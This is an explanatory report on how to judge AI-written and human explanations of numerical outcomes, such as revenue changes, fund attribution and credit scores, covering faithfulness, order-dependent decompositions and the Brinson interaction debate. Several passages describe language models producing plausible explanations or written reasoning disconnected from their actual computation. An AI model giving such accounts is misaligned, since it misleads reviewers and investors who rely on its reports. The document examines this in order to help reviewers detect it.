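# Judging whether AI explanations of numerical outcomes are faithful or merely plausible

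## What an explanation of a number claims

Companies, funds and banks regularly have to explain numerical results, such as a rise in revenue, a fund's lag behind its index, or a drop in an applicant's credit score. The usual explanation names a few factors and gives each a share of the result. Accountants and analysts have written such explanations for decades, and language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now write them too. These explanations are harder to check than they look, because one short paragraph can make several kinds of claim at once.

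A small example will help define the terms. A company sells one product. Last year it charged 10 per unit and sold 100 units; this year it charged 12 and sold 130. Revenue is price times quantity, so it rose by 560, from 1,000 to 1,560.

The 560 is the *outcome*, the number to be explained. An outcome is usually a difference, either between two dates or between a result and a benchmark, so it needs a *baseline* to compare against, which here is last year's figures. If the company compared its results with its budget instead, it would have a different outcome to explain, even though it had sold the same goods. A *driver* is anything named in the explanation as responsible for part of the outcome. Price and quantity are drivers that appear in the revenue formula, but a marketing campaign can also be a driver, even though it isn't in the formula.

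An *attribution*, or decomposition, divides the outcome into amounts and assigns them to drivers. Any amount left unassigned is the *residual*. Price times quantity gives revenue exactly, so an attribution of the 560 to those two drivers need not leave a residual. A fund's performance is harder to attribute in full. If a fund beats its index by 2.0 percentage points and an analyst can trace 1.7 of them to the choice of industries and shares, the other 0.3 is residual.

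The word *variance* causes confusion because statisticians and accountants use it differently. In statistics it means the average squared distance of a quantity from its mean, which measures spread and can never be negative. In budgeting it means the gap between plan and result, which can go either way and which accountants label favorable or unfavorable. This report uses "budget variance" for the accountants' sense and plain "variance" for the statisticians'.

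### Who writes these explanations

Many of these explanations are compulsory. Under securities regulation, a public company in the United States that reports a material change in revenue must describe how much of the change came from prices, sales volume and new products. The regulation, as reproduced in Deloitte's *Subpart 229.300*, also requires the company to give the "underlying reasons" for material changes, in figures and in words. It does not specify a method for dividing a revenue change among prices, volume and new products.

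Similarly, a release by the SEC, the US securities regulator, required funds to discuss the factors, strategies and techniques that materially affected their performance. Franklin Templeton (2026), a large fund manager, still refers investors to such a discussion in its funds' annual reports. A federal rule in the eCFR, the online code of US regulations, requires lenders to notify applicants of the action they take, and Federal Reserve guidance covers applicants' right to ask why they were refused.

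Other explanations stay inside the firm. Finance departments review their budget variances every month. Bank risk desks compare each day's trading profit with the profit that market moves should have produced. They watch the residual closely, because a large one suggests that nobody has understood a position or that a pricing model contains a mistake.

Language models came into this work through the written commentary that accompanies the table. FactSet (2024), a supplier of financial data and software, launched a product in which a language model turns a fund's attribution report into text in 30 to 60 seconds. For the companies that mattered most, the text gives each company's impact on the fund and summarizes what drove that company's own performance. FactSet links every sentence to the numbers behind it, which lets a reader check the impact. The links help much less in checking the summary,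 because a 40 percent rise in a share price is not evidence of what caused it.

In May 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced ten ready-to-run agents in *Agents for financial services*, including one that closes a company's books at month-end and one that reads earnings transcripts and filings. It also publishes written instructions for Claude to follow in such tasks. One set, *Variance Analysis*, contains formulas for splitting a budget variance into drivers and a checklist for the narrative, which should be "causal" and explain why something happened as well as what happened. It lists phrases to avoid, including "various small items" for a material amount, which would leave a residual unexplained.

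A shorter set of instructions, *Variance commentary*, has Claude look at the activity behind an account, such as the mix of vendors or the change in headcount, and write "driver unclear" when the data do not reveal a driver. This is good advice, because a fluent writer can always fill the table's driver column, even without evidence. Anthropic's *Finance* page adds that qualified professionals should review all outputs before anyone uses them in reports or filings. To do this properly, a reviewer has to know what kind of claim each sentence makes.

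### Three sentences about the same 560

Suppose a language model receives the four figures in the example and writes: "Volume drove most of the growth. Price added 200. The marketing campaign caused the growth." Each of these claims needs different support, though a manager could read them as three facts of the same sort.

"Volume drove most of the growth" ranks quantity ahead of price without committing the writer to an exact amount. Quantity rose by 30 percent and price by only 20, which gives the ranking some support even before the 560 is divided between them. A ranking can hold under several ways of dividing the total, but it may not when two drivers are close together. "Drove" is also ambiguous, because an accountant may mean only that the quantity term contributed more to the sum, while a reader may well think that customers' demand caused the growth.

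The amount in "Price added 200" depends on a convention. The 200 comes from multiplying the price rise of 2 by last year's 100 units. Multiplying by this year's 130 units gives 260, and the sales records do not settle which quantity is right. The instructions in Anthropic's document show how easy this is to miss, because they use both conventions. Their basic formula for price and volume values a price change at the new quantity, which gives 260 here. A later formula that also separates out product mix values it at the old quantity, which gives 200. Both results are arithmetically correct, but a reader who sees only "Price added 200" cannot tell which formula the writer used.

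"The marketing campaign caused the growth" is a causal claim, meaning that the growth would not have happened without the campaign. None of the four figures is evidence for that, since revenue might have gone up by 560 anyway because a competitor closed. Supporting the claim requires evidence from outside the revenue formula, such as sales in a region where the campaign did not run. The claim also attributes all of the growth to the campaign, including whatever growth came from charging 12 instead of 10. Perhaps the campaign made the higher price possible, but that would be a further causal claim that also needs evidence.

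### What an explanation can be true to

An explanation of a number can be true to the calculation, to the causes in the world, or to a model's own computation. The calculation is the arithmetic that leads from the inputs to the number, and anyone who has the formula and the figures can check an explanation against it. The causes are the events and decisions that changed the inputs, such as a campaign, a competitor or a price increase. A model's computation is relevant when the number is itself a model's output, such as a credit score, a revenue forecast or the size of an automated trade. An explanation can then be right or wrong about which inputs the model used and how it used them, but the model's use of them may have little to do with how the borrower or the market will behave.

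An explanation can describe a calculation correctly and still be wrong about the causes. A March 2026 article from the CFA Institute, a professional body for investment analysts, gives an example from research by Marcos López de Prado and Vincent Zoonekynd on factor models. These models express investment returns as a sum of contributions from a few common influences. In one model, the correct coefficient on liquidity (roughly, how easily an asset trades) was +0.08, but when the model included a wrong control variable, the estimate was −0.04.

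Suppose the liquidity factor rises by 5 percent in some quarter. An analyst who relies on the faulty model will report that liquidity lowered the portfolio's return by 0.2 percentage points, while the correct model would show that it raised the return by 0.4. The report's arithmetic is correct, and a colleague who compares the text with the model's figures will find no errors. The report is still wrong about both the size and the direction of liquidity's effect. Checking how well the model fits the data would not have exposed the problem, because the faulty model fitted better than the correct one.

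A model's computation can likewise fail to match the world. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023), a study of models that explain their answers to questions about images, distinguishes whether an explanation reflects how the model decided from whether it gives a correct argument for the task. Suppose a credit model marks an applicant down because of a typing error in the income field. A true explanation of the score would mention the mistyped income. An explanation based on the applicant's heavy debts may give a much better reason for refusing the loan, but it would be a false explanation of the score.

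### Faithful and plausible

Research on language processing distinguishes between *plausible* and *faithful* explanations. Later work cites the definitions in Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. An explanation is plausible to the extent that it convinces people, and faithful to the extent that it accurately reflects the reasoning that led to the model's answer. The terms predate the paper, which traces "faithful interpretability" back to 1985. Jacovi and Goldberg objected that researchers kept conflating the two properties, often without naming the one they were measuring.

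It is easy to build a system whose explanations are plausible but not faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a model with a second component that generates explanations and is trained on ones written by people. The component learns to write what a person would find reasonable, but nothing ties its text to the main model's decision. They then imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend. A convincing explanation that does not match the model's reasoning would leave the judge worse off than an explanation that looked bad.

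Jacovi and Goldberg argue that asking people to rate explanations cannot measure faithfulness. If the raters knew how the model had reached its answer, they would not need the explanation. Since they do not know, they can only report whether it convinces them. Better user performance does not show that an explanation is faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a hypothetical system that highlights random meaningful words in a text when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and would do better at their task, even though the highlights have nothing to do with the model's reasoning.

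Jacovi and Goldberg's argument applies fully to a model's own computation, which was their subject, but it needs a qualification when applied to numbers in general. A reader can check an explanation of the 560 against the calculation, because the formula is public and the multiplication takes a minute. Causes are harder to check, but evidence about the campaign exists or somebody can collect it. So anyone who calls an explanation of a number "faithful" needs to say whether they mean faithful to the calculation, to the causes, or to the model's computation. The explanation can be plausible whether or not it is faithful to any of these. Jacovi and Goldberg's follow-up, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), treats plausibility as independent both of whether the model was right and of whether the explanation is faithful, and calls pursuing it an ethical issue.

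Faithfulness also comes in degrees. An explanation of a large model is an approximation and must leave something out, so a determined critic will always find an input on which the explanation and the model differ. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore call strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn" and ask for a graded measure, which researchers are still looking for, that would let users judge whether a method is faithful enough for a certain task or range of inputs. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a doctoral thesis, researchers cannot observe a model's decision process directly and rely on various proxies, whose results can differ between tasks or models. A statement about the arithmetic of price and quantity, however, can be entirely correct.

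### A chart of signals and the reason for one trade

Plausible explanations of numbers are older than language models. CFA Institute's *Did the Manager Change the Model or Just the Settings?* describes dozens of letters in which fund managers explained their losses. The explanations were nearly the same each time: the market was unusual, certain factors were headwinds, and the manager had refined the settings.

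A companion article, CFA Institute's *The Question That Reveals Whether a Quant Manager Can Explain* (2026), proposes a harder question for managers who let models choose their trades: why did the model buy this stock last quarter? Some managers describe their research process. The description may be accurate, but it would fit any other trade equally well. More sophisticated managers produce a feature-importance chart, often made of SHAP values, which are scores that divide a statistical model's single prediction among its input features.

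Such a chart is an attribution. Its outcome is the gap between the model's prediction for this stock and a baseline prediction, and its drivers are the signals that went into the model. It can show that recent price momentum counted for more than valuation, but not why momentum of that strength should have led to a purchase, or whether the model would have bought without it. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) also point out in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* that feature attribution often measures how sensitive an output is to small changes in the input, which may differ from the effect of a change that a person would care about.

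The CFA Institute article sorts the answers into three grades. In a strong answer, the manager names the signals behind the trade and connects them to economic logic. In a standard answer, the manager names the signals but cannot explain why they should have had that effect. In a concerning answer, the manager cites the fund's overall performance instead. The article reports one author's impressions from a year of meetings and doesn't count how many managers gave each kind of answer. The question is still a good one because a manager cannot prepare the answer in advance.

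The top grade, though, requires an explanation to identify which signals in the model's computation produced the trade and to show why, given how markets work, they should have. These demands can conflict. A manager skilled at telling stories can find an economic reason for almost any purchase, including one that the model made because of an error in its data. In that case, the faithful explanation is the error, which is embarrassing to admit. A language model can supply economic reasons even faster. Asking it to write out its reasoning first does not solve the problem because, as Madsen and colleagues observe, the written reasoning may be plausible but unconnected to the computation that produced the answer. An investor who asks about a trade should therefore find out what the model computed before hearing why the trade made sense.

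## Why the order of the steps changes the answer

In the revenue example, price adds either 200 or 260, depending on whether it changes before or after quantity. If price changes first, it adds 200, and quantity then adds 360 because the 30 extra units sell at the new price of 12. If quantity changes first, the extra units sell at the old price of 10 and add only 300, and price then adds 260.

The 60 that shifts between price and quantity is the price increase of 2 on each of the 30 extra units. It exists only because both drivers changed, and it is attributed to whichever driver is changed last. An analyst can also change each driver alone, resetting it before changing the other. Price then accounts for 200 and quantity for 300, which leaves the 60 as a residual.

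| Method | Price | Quantity | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price first | 200 | 360 | 0 |
| Quantity first | 260 | 300 | 0 |
| Each driver alone | 200 | 300 | 60 |

### Two methods and their formulas

Changing each driver alone is *one-at-a-time* attribution, which risk managers also call "bump and reset". Moving the drivers in turn, and leaving each one at its final value, is *sequential updating*, or a "waterfall". Suppose a formula f turns three drivers a, b and c into the number of interest, and let the subscripts 0 and 1 mark baseline and final values. The amounts are then:

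| Driver | One at a time | Sequential, in the order a, b, c |
|---|---|---|
| a | f(a₁, b₀, c₀) − f(a₀, b₀, c₀) | f(a₁, b₀, c₀) − f(a₀, b₀, c₀) |
| b | f(a₀, b₁, c₀) − f(a₀, b₀, c₀) | f(a₁, b₁, c₀) − f(a₁, b₀, c₀) |
| c | f(a₀, b₀, c₁) − f(a₀, b₀, c₀) | f(a₁, b₁, c₁) − f(a₁, b₁, c₀) |

The sequential column never leaves a residual because its intermediate values cancel when added. Both f(a₁, b₀, c₀) and f(a₁, b₁, c₀) appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the sum is the final value minus the baseline value, which is the outcome. This happens for any formula and any order, so a perfect total is no evidence that the analyst chose a sensible order.

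With d drivers there are d! possible orders (d × (d − 1) × … × 1), or 6 for three drivers and 3,628,800 for ten.

Junike, Stier and Christiansen (2025) observe in *Profit and loss decomposition in continuous time and approximations* that most practitioners have used a single arbitrary order, applied once to the whole year. In life insurance, the financial driver is usually moved before the mortality driver, and Atchadé, Christiansen and colleagues (2026) ask in *How the interpolation of life tables affects the decomposition of life insurance* why the order should not be reversed. In *On the decomposition of an insurer's profits and losses* (2021), Marcus Christiansen had already called order dependence the main disadvantage of sequential updating.

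Regulation also leaves the order of updating open. Under Solvency II, the European Union's rules for insurers, a firm must review the "causes and sources" of its profits and losses at least once a year, according to the text in *Profit and loss attribution* from EIOPA, the EU's insurance supervisor. A more detailed article, also on EIOPA's site, requires the firm to specify the profit or loss, the major business units, the categories of risk, and the attribution to those units and categories, but does not list the order of updating.

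### A dollar bond in a European portfolio

Flaig and Junike (2023), in *Profit and loss attribution*, used real data to measure how much the order matters for a US corporate bond, an investment that many European insurers hold. Their bond has an A credit rating and pays in dollars. They kept its maturity at ten years throughout, as insurers often do when one bond represents a whole group. The daily data cover twenty business years, from the end of 2002 to the end of 2022.

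The three drivers of the bond's value in euros are the US ten-year interest rate, the credit spread (the extra yield investors demand for lending to a company) and the exchange rate. The formula divides the exchange rate by (1 + interest rate + credit spread) raised to the tenth power, so the effect of each driver depends on the other two. For instance, a stronger dollar raises the bond's euro value more when its dollar price is high.

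One-at-a-time attribution left a large residual in some years. In 2020, with quarterly steps, it was −2.4 percent of the bond's face value, so the three separate amounts together overstated the result by 2.4 percentage points. On a holding of 100 million euros, that is a discrepancy of 2.4 million euros not attributed to any driver. The average absolute residual over the twenty years was 0.4 points with annual or quarterly steps and 0.3 with daily ones.

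Sequential updating left no residual, but the six orders gave different amounts. In 2022, again with quarterly steps, the largest and smallest amounts for the exchange rate were 1.9 points apart. With monthly steps, the average gap over the twenty years was between 0.2 and 0.4 points, depending on the driver. The gap was small enough to ignore in many years, but it was often largest in turbulent ones such as 2008, 2020 and 2022, when people most want to know what happened.

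### What shorter steps can and cannot fix

A possible remedy is to cut the year into shorter intervals, attribute the change in each one separately and add up the results. In the revenue example, suppose 1,000 and 1,560 are annual rates of revenue at the start and end of a year, and price and quantity both rise evenly in between. With twelve monthly steps, the change attributed to price is 227.5 if price moves first each month and 232.5 if it moves second. The gap between the orders shrinks from 60 to 5, as does the one-at-a-time residual. As the steps get shorter, all the methods approach 230 for price and 330 for quantity.

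The limit depends on when each driver changed. If the company raised its price in January and sales grew only from March onward, monthly steps attribute 200 to price and 360 to quantity in either order, because the two drivers never move in the same month. Short steps are therefore an improvement, since they replace the analyst's convention with the actual timing of the changes. They don't help if the price and sales jump at the same time, because the 60 then falls within a single interval, however short.

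Market prices are closer to this case, since they jitter all day and often do so together. Junike and colleagues proved that as the intervals shrink, the amounts from each order approach a limit, but that limit can differ between orders. The difference comes from the drivers' *covariation*, roughly the sum of the products of their simultaneous changes over ever shorter intervals. This sum shrinks to zero for drivers that move smoothly, but not for two jittery prices that tend to move together or in opposite directions. If every pair of drivers has zero covariation, all orders share one limit and the one-at-a-time residual disappears.

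The theorem also needs a smooth formula, without kinks. Junike and colleagues give a counterexample in which a portfolio's value is the absolute difference between two drivers that are always equal, so the portfolio is always worth zero. Yet as the steps shrink, sequential updating assigns an ever larger gain to one driver and an equal loss to the other, which keeps the total correct.

The bond data fit the theory fairly well. Daily changes in the interest rate and the credit spread had a correlation of −0.64, so their covariation was far from zero. Flaig and Junike found that the residuals and the differences between orders remained even with daily steps. The exchange rate moved more independently, and the gap between the highest and lowest amounts attributed to it, averaged over the years, fell from 0.4 points with annual steps to 0.1 with daily ones.

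Shorter steps did not always help. The interest rate's range for 2003 grew when the steps were shortened. The table shows it alongside two of the cases above.

| Percentage points of face value | Annual | Quarterly | Monthly | Daily |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-at-a-time residual, 2020 | −0.6 | −2.4 | −0.8 | −0.5 |
| Range across orders, exchange rate, 2022 | 1.2 | 1.9 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Range across orders, interest rate, 2003 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.9 |

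In the first two rows, switching from annual to quarterly steps would have made the problem worse. Averaging the six orders removes the dependence on order but not on step length. The averaged amount for the exchange rate in 2022 ranged from 3.92 to 4.87 points, depending on the step length.

A simulation by Junike and colleagues supports this. They generated 1,000 possible one-year histories for an option to buy a foreign stock, with the stock price, the interest rate, the exchange rate and the passing of time as the four drivers. One-at-a-time attribution left a substantial residual at every step length from a year to a day. They recommend using monthly or weekly steps and averaging the results from one order and its reverse.

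That advice assumes monthly or weekly data exist. Atchadé and colleagues studied a policy that pays out if a 45-year-old customer is still alive 25 years later. Its value is a discount factor times a survival probability. The discount factor changes daily with bond prices, but the survival probability comes from life tables that are published once a year. To use daily steps, the insurer has to fill in the survival probability for the days between tables.

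Atchadé and colleagues compared two of the ways to do that, using German data and a payout of 100,000 euros. One draws a straight line between successive tables, while the other keeps the old table until the new one arrives. The choice hardly matters if the insurer reports at the end of December. With mid-year reporting, mortality's contribution in the policy's tenth year was close to zero with the straight line and almost 400 euros per customer with the old table. In this example, the choice between these assumptions, needed only to make short steps possible, had a much larger effect than the order of updating, which made little difference.

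### A currency loss that one order hides

Some orders can remove a driver from the explanation altogether. Flaig and Junike demonstrate this with a European investor who owns one unit of the S&P 500, the index of large US companies, at the start of 2003. The index stands at 880 and a dollar costs 0.95 euros, so the holding is worth 836 euros. To guard against a weaker dollar, the investor agrees to sell 880 dollars at the end of the year at the same 0.95 rate. This hedge covers the starting value of the shares but not any later gains.

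During the year, the index rose to 1,110 and the dollar fell to 0.79 euros. The shares were then worth 876.9 euros and the hedge had earned 140.8, for a total of 1,017.7. The outcome to explain is a gain of 181.7 euros.

If the exchange rate moves first, while the index is still at 880, the shares lose 140.8 euros and the hedge gains 140.8, so the currency contributes zero and the stock market accounts for the whole gain of 181.7 euros. If the index moves first, it adds 230 points at 0.95 euros each, or 218.5 euros. The dollar then falls while the investor holds 1,110 dollars' worth of shares and a hedge for only 880. The unhedged 230 dollars lose 0.16 euros each, so the currency contributes −36.8 euros.

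A manager who sees only the currency-first figures could conclude that the hedge was complete and leave it alone. Flaig and Junike warn of this kind of bad hedging decision. They also point out that the portfolio gained 22 percent while the index gained 26, which would be odd if the currency had played no part. The currency-first waterfall leaves no residual. One-at-a-time attribution also gives the currency zero, but it leaves a residual of −36.8, which a careful reader would question.

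Flaig and Junike recommend averaging the orders. Averaging 0 and −36.8 attributes −18.4 euros to the currency, and averaging 181.7 and 218.5 attributes 200.1 euros to the stock market. The December 2023 version of their paper, however, prints 20.45 for the currency and 161.25 for the stock market. Their formula does not produce these numbers, because an average has to lie between the figures that go into it and neither of these does. The currency figure also has the wrong sign, showing a gain where the falling dollar caused a loss.

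The error may come from mixing up the hedged and unhedged holdings. Without the hedge, the shares would have gained 40.9 euros, and 20.45 is half of that. The error does not undermine the argument, because the correct average also gives the currency a nonzero contribution. The journal version, *Profit and loss attribution* (2024), again uses a foreign stock in its abstract to argue that sequential updating can miss a relevant driver.

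The printed figures pass the most common check on an attribution, because 20.45 and 161.25 add up to 181.7. Any other figure for the currency would also pass, as long as the remainder was attributed to the stock market. A reviewer who checked only that the amounts matched the total would have missed the error, whether a person or a language model wrote the paragraph. To catch it, the reviewer would have to recalculate the figures, or at least notice that a European holding spare dollars should not have profited when the dollar fell.

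### Claims that hold in every order

Some statements about drivers are true whatever the order. Quantity contributed more than price to the growth of 560 whichever driver moves first, by 360 to 200 or by 300 to 260. But "price added 200" is true in only one order, so a writer who wants to give a figure can either name the order or say that price added between 200 and 260.

This lets a reader sort the claims in an explanation without first deciding which order is best. If a claim holds in every order, it does not depend on that choice. If it holds only in some, the writer needs to say which one they used. If it holds in none, as with the 20.45 euros, there is a mistake somewhere.

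A ranking holds in both orders only if one factor is far enough ahead. Suppose quantity had risen to 122 instead of 130. It would still have grown faster than price, by 22 percent against 20. With price changed first, quantity would contribute 264 and price 200, but with quantity changed first, quantity would contribute 220 and price 244. When price rises by 20 percent, quantity has to rise by more than 25 percent to rank first in both orders. "Volume was the main driver" can therefore be a fair summary in one quarter and an artifact of the formula in the next, and readers can't tell which from the wording alone.

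The check takes more work with more drivers, but the work grows more slowly than the number of orders, because a driver's amount depends on which other drivers have already moved, not on the order in which they moved. Ten drivers can be arranged in about 3.6 million orders, but each driver has at most 512 possible amounts, and a computer can quickly find the largest and smallest if the formula is simple. Published figures are sometimes enough. In the bond study, the averaged contribution of the exchange rate in 2022 was at least 3.92 points at every step length, and the orders were never more than 1.9 points apart, so the statement "The dollar's rise helped the euro investor in 2022" is true in every order.

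The standard is strict, and some sentences that fail it are worth keeping. "The weaker dollar cost the investor money" fails for the hedged portfolio, because the currency-first order makes the cost zero. Yet it is a sensible thing to tell the investor, who did hold 230 unprotected dollars by the end of the year. The sentence should include its condition: "Given how far the shares had risen, the weaker dollar cost the investor 36.8 euros."

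## Who gets the credit for an interaction

In the revenue example, 60 of the growth existed only because price and quantity both rose. Such an amount is called an *interaction*. Explanations of why a fund beat its benchmark also involve interactions. There, the drivers are people's decisions, so how the interaction is treated affects who gets the credit.

A fund manager can beat a benchmark in two ways. *Allocation* means giving more weight than the benchmark does to sectors that do well and less to the others. *Selection* means picking better securities within a sector than the benchmark holds.

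Suppose a benchmark has 40 percent in technology, which returns 10 percent, and 60 percent in utilities, which returns 5 percent, for a total return of 7 percent. A fund has 60 percent in technology and 40 percent in utilities, and its holdings in those sectors return 14 and 4 percent, for a total return of 10 percent. The outcome to explain is the fund's excess return of 3 percentage points.

### The Brinson formulas

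Most equity funds divide their excess return with a model named after the investment manager Gary Brinson. It has two versions, Brinson-Fachler from 1985 and Brinson-Hood-Beebower from 1986. CFA Institute's *Guide for Best Practices in Return Attribution Reporting* (2025), a draft published for comment, explains that the versions differ only in how they calculate each sector's allocation.

For a sector i, let wᵢ be its weight in the fund and Wᵢ its weight in the benchmark. Let Rᵢ be the fund's return in the sector, Bᵢ the benchmark's return in the sector, and B the benchmark's overall return.

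| Effect | Formula for sector i |
|---|---|
| Allocation, Brinson-Hood-Beebower | (wᵢ − Wᵢ) × Bᵢ |
| Allocation, Brinson-Fachler | (wᵢ − Wᵢ) × (Bᵢ − B) |
| Selection | Wᵢ × (Rᵢ − Bᵢ) |
| Interaction | (wᵢ − Wᵢ) × (Rᵢ − Bᵢ) |

Allocation combines the fund's weights with the benchmark's returns, so the fund's choice of shares has no influence on it. Selection does the reverse and values the fund's choice of shares at the benchmark's weights. Interaction is whatever these two leave over. In the example, the formulas give these amounts, in percentage points:

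| | Allocation, Brinson-Hood-Beebower | Allocation, Brinson-Fachler | Selection | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology | 2.0 | 0.6 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Utilities | −1.0 | 0.4 | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| Whole fund | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Both versions put total allocation at 1 point, but they give utilities opposite signs. Brinson-Hood-Beebower counts the fund's smaller holding in that sector as a loss of 1 point, because utilities had a positive return and the fund missed some of it. Brinson-Fachler counts it as a gain of 0.4 points, because utilities returned less than the benchmark as a whole.

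The credit for each sector differs between the formulas because the older one compares a sector's return with the whole benchmark's, while the 1986 one in effect compares it with zero. The total is the same because both sets of weights add up to 100 percent, so subtracting the benchmark's return from every sector's return doesn't change it. A fund with two sectors can't underweight one without overweighting the other, so moving 20 percent of the money from utilities to technology was a single decision. It earned 20 percent of the 5-point difference between their returns, or 1 point.

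The Brinson-Fachler amounts are closer to how managers think, since few managers would regret avoiding a sector that lagged. CFA Institute makes the same judgment in its draft. A sentence such as "the underweight in utilities hurt performance" can still come from a correct calculation with the 1986 formula, so a reader has to know which formula was used to interpret it.

### A stock picker or a sector allocator

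Many reports leave out the interaction column and fold its amount into one of the others:

| Treatment of the interaction | Allocation | Selection | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shown separately | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Folded into selection | 1 | 2 | – |
| Folded into allocation | 2 | 1 | – |

In the second row, 2 of the 3 points come from choosing shares, so the manager looks like a stock picker. In the third row, 2 of the 3 points come from choosing sectors, so the same manager looks like a sector allocator. A language model given only one of these rows could write a convincing profile of the manager, and all its figures would match that row.

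Where the interaction goes is another case of order dependence. Folding it into selection is the same as sequential updating that changes the sector weights first, and folding it into allocation is the same as changing the returns first. Showing it separately is one-at-a-time attribution with the residual labelled as the interaction. The claim "stock picking was the main source of the excess return" is true in only one of the two orders, whereas "allocation and selection each added at least a point" is true in both.

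### Campisi's case for selection

An analyst might hope to settle the order by looking at the manager's actual decisions. Stephen Campisi, a portfolio manager, and David Spaulding, a performance measurement consultant, had argued about this for five years when they set out their positions in *Interaction effect* (2009), on Spaulding's blog, Investment Performance Guy. Campisi holds that the interaction always belongs to selection, and his *Debunking the Interaction Myth* calls it a "spurious effect" of incorrect analysis.

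His argument has four premises. Attribution should measure the effects of the manager's decisions. The manager first decides how much to put in each sector and then what to buy there. Nobody makes an interaction decision. Once the manager has made the sector decision, the analyst has to take that decision as given when measuring the choice of shares.

Spaulding accepts the first and third premises, and accepts the second for managers who work from the top down. Alex Pestana, a reader of the blog, asked how an "interaction specialist" on an investment team would work. Spaulding replied that such a specialist could add value only if she knew in advance how her colleagues' choices would turn out and could override them.

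The dispute is therefore about the fourth premise. When the manager in the example picks technology shares, the fund has already allocated 60 percent of its money to that sector. In Campisi's view, calculating selection with the benchmark's 40 percent ignores that decision. With the fund's own weights, selection is 2.4 points in technology and −0.4 in utilities, for a total of 2 points and no interaction term.

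Campisi adds that a decision to buy a share always includes a decision about how much to buy. He points to fundamental indexes, which hold the same companies as ordinary indexes in different amounts. This is true, but it only partly supports his argument. The relative amounts of the shares within technology already affect the fund's 14 percent return there, whichever sector weight the analyst uses, so only the total amount in the sector is in dispute. His argument is stronger for managers who choose shares one by one, because their sector totals result from those choices.

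He also gives an example that he thinks disproves the concept outright. A manager holds too little of a strong sector and picks poor shares within it. Both decisions are mistakes, but their interaction is positive, as if the two mistakes had produced a gain.

Suppose the benchmark had 40 percent in technology and its technology shares returned 10 percent, while a fund had only 20 percent there and its shares returned 8 percent. Selection at the benchmark's weight is −0.8 points. But the fund had only half that much money in technology, so its poor picks cost it 0.4 points, and the interaction of +0.4 corrects the overstated loss. Unless the fund sells short, the correction can never exceed the selection loss, so the two mistakes, holding too little technology and picking poor shares within it, never add up to a gain. The arithmetic is consistent, though Campisi is right that a positive interaction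 looks absurd on a line of its own.

### Spaulding's case for keeping the decisions apart

Spaulding argues that the allocation and selection figures are meant to judge two decisions separately. The fund's sector weight results from the allocation decision, so a selection figure that uses it mixes the two. Analysts likewise calculate allocation from the benchmark's returns to keep the effect of selection out. Nobody decides an interaction, but Spaulding doesn't see this as a problem, because two decisions can have a joint result that neither would have had alone.

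An essay from his firm, The Spaulding Group, gives an example. The benchmark has 10 percent in financial companies, which return 4 percent, while the benchmark as a whole returns 2.5 percent. The manager puts only 5 percent in the sector but picks well and earns 4.6 percent there. In hundredths of a percentage point, allocation is about −8, selection is +6 and the interaction is −3. Folding the interaction into selection halves the credit for good picks, from 6 to 3, because of the poor decision to hold less of the sector.

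Spaulding would assign the −3 to allocation. In general, he wants an analyst to examine each interaction and use explicit rules to assign it to allocation, selection or both. His second choice is to show the interaction separately, and his last is to add it to selection automatically, which he calls arbitrary.

Carl Bacon, who has written textbooks on performance measurement, sided with Campisi on the blog. Most managers allocate to sectors and then pick shares, he wrote, so including the interaction in selection follows their process and is not arbitrary. He also rejected Spaulding's rule that when a manager underweights a sector and then picks badly in it, the positive interaction shows that the underweight was wise. Bacon replied that managers underweight a sector because they expect it to lag other sectors, not because they expect to pick poor shares there. Bacon's argument is stronger,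 since Spaulding's rule would credit the allocator with foreseeing a colleague's mistakes.

Case-by-case rules can also make selection figures impossible to compare over time. If the interaction goes to selection in one quarter and to allocation in the next, the first selection figure includes it and the second doesn't. Bacon had seen reports that switched in this way from month to month, and others that omitted the interaction or divided it equally.

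Still, Campisi's argument does not show that the benchmark-weighted figure is wrong. Suppose one person sets the sector weights in the two-sector fund and another picks the technology shares. The picker's shares beat the benchmark's technology shares by 4 percentage points. Her selection figure is 1.6 points at the benchmark's weight and 2.4 at the fund's, and the extra 0.8 exists because a colleague gave her more money to invest. The 1.6 seems fairer for setting her bonus, but a client who wants to know what her picks added to this fund, given its weights, needs the 2.4. Spaulding concedes that folding probably does little harm when a single manager makes both decisions.

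### Geometric methods do not remove the choice

Some firms avoid the question by measuring excess return as a ratio. In the example, the *arithmetic* excess return is 10 − 7 = 3 percentage points, and the *geometric* one is 1.10 ÷ 1.07 − 1, or 2.80 percent. Geometric results compound neatly over several years, and CFA Institute's draft states that the geometric method does not calculate a separate interaction, because selection includes it.

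In *Exposure Draft Guide for Best Practices in Return Attribution Reporting*, a letter to the institute, Spaulding (2025) objected that the absence of an interaction in geometric attribution is a choice rather than a property of the method. If an analyst calculates geometric selection at the benchmark's weights, an interaction appears. Spaulding reports that Bacon, whose own geometric model includes the interaction in selection, acknowledged this to him.

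The two-sector example supports his point. A fund with the manager's sector weights and the benchmark's returns would have earned 8 percent, so allocation is 1.08 ÷ 1.07 − 1, or 0.93 percent, and selection is 1.10 ÷ 1.08 − 1, or 1.85 percent. They compound to the full 2.80 percent, leaving no remainder. But a fund with the benchmark's weights and the manager's returns would also have earned 8 percent, so if the analyst takes that step first, selection is 0.93 percent and allocation is 1.85 percent. If the analyst changes each driver alone, both effects are 0.93 percent, and a geometric interaction of 0.91 percent remains.

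In *Geometric Attribution and the Interaction Effect*, Weber reached a similar result for a method by Burnie, Knowles and Teder that practitioners often assume has no interaction. When he derived the method directly from Brinson-Fachler, an interaction arose between sectors as well as within them, which does not happen in the arithmetic version.

### What the CFA Institute recommended

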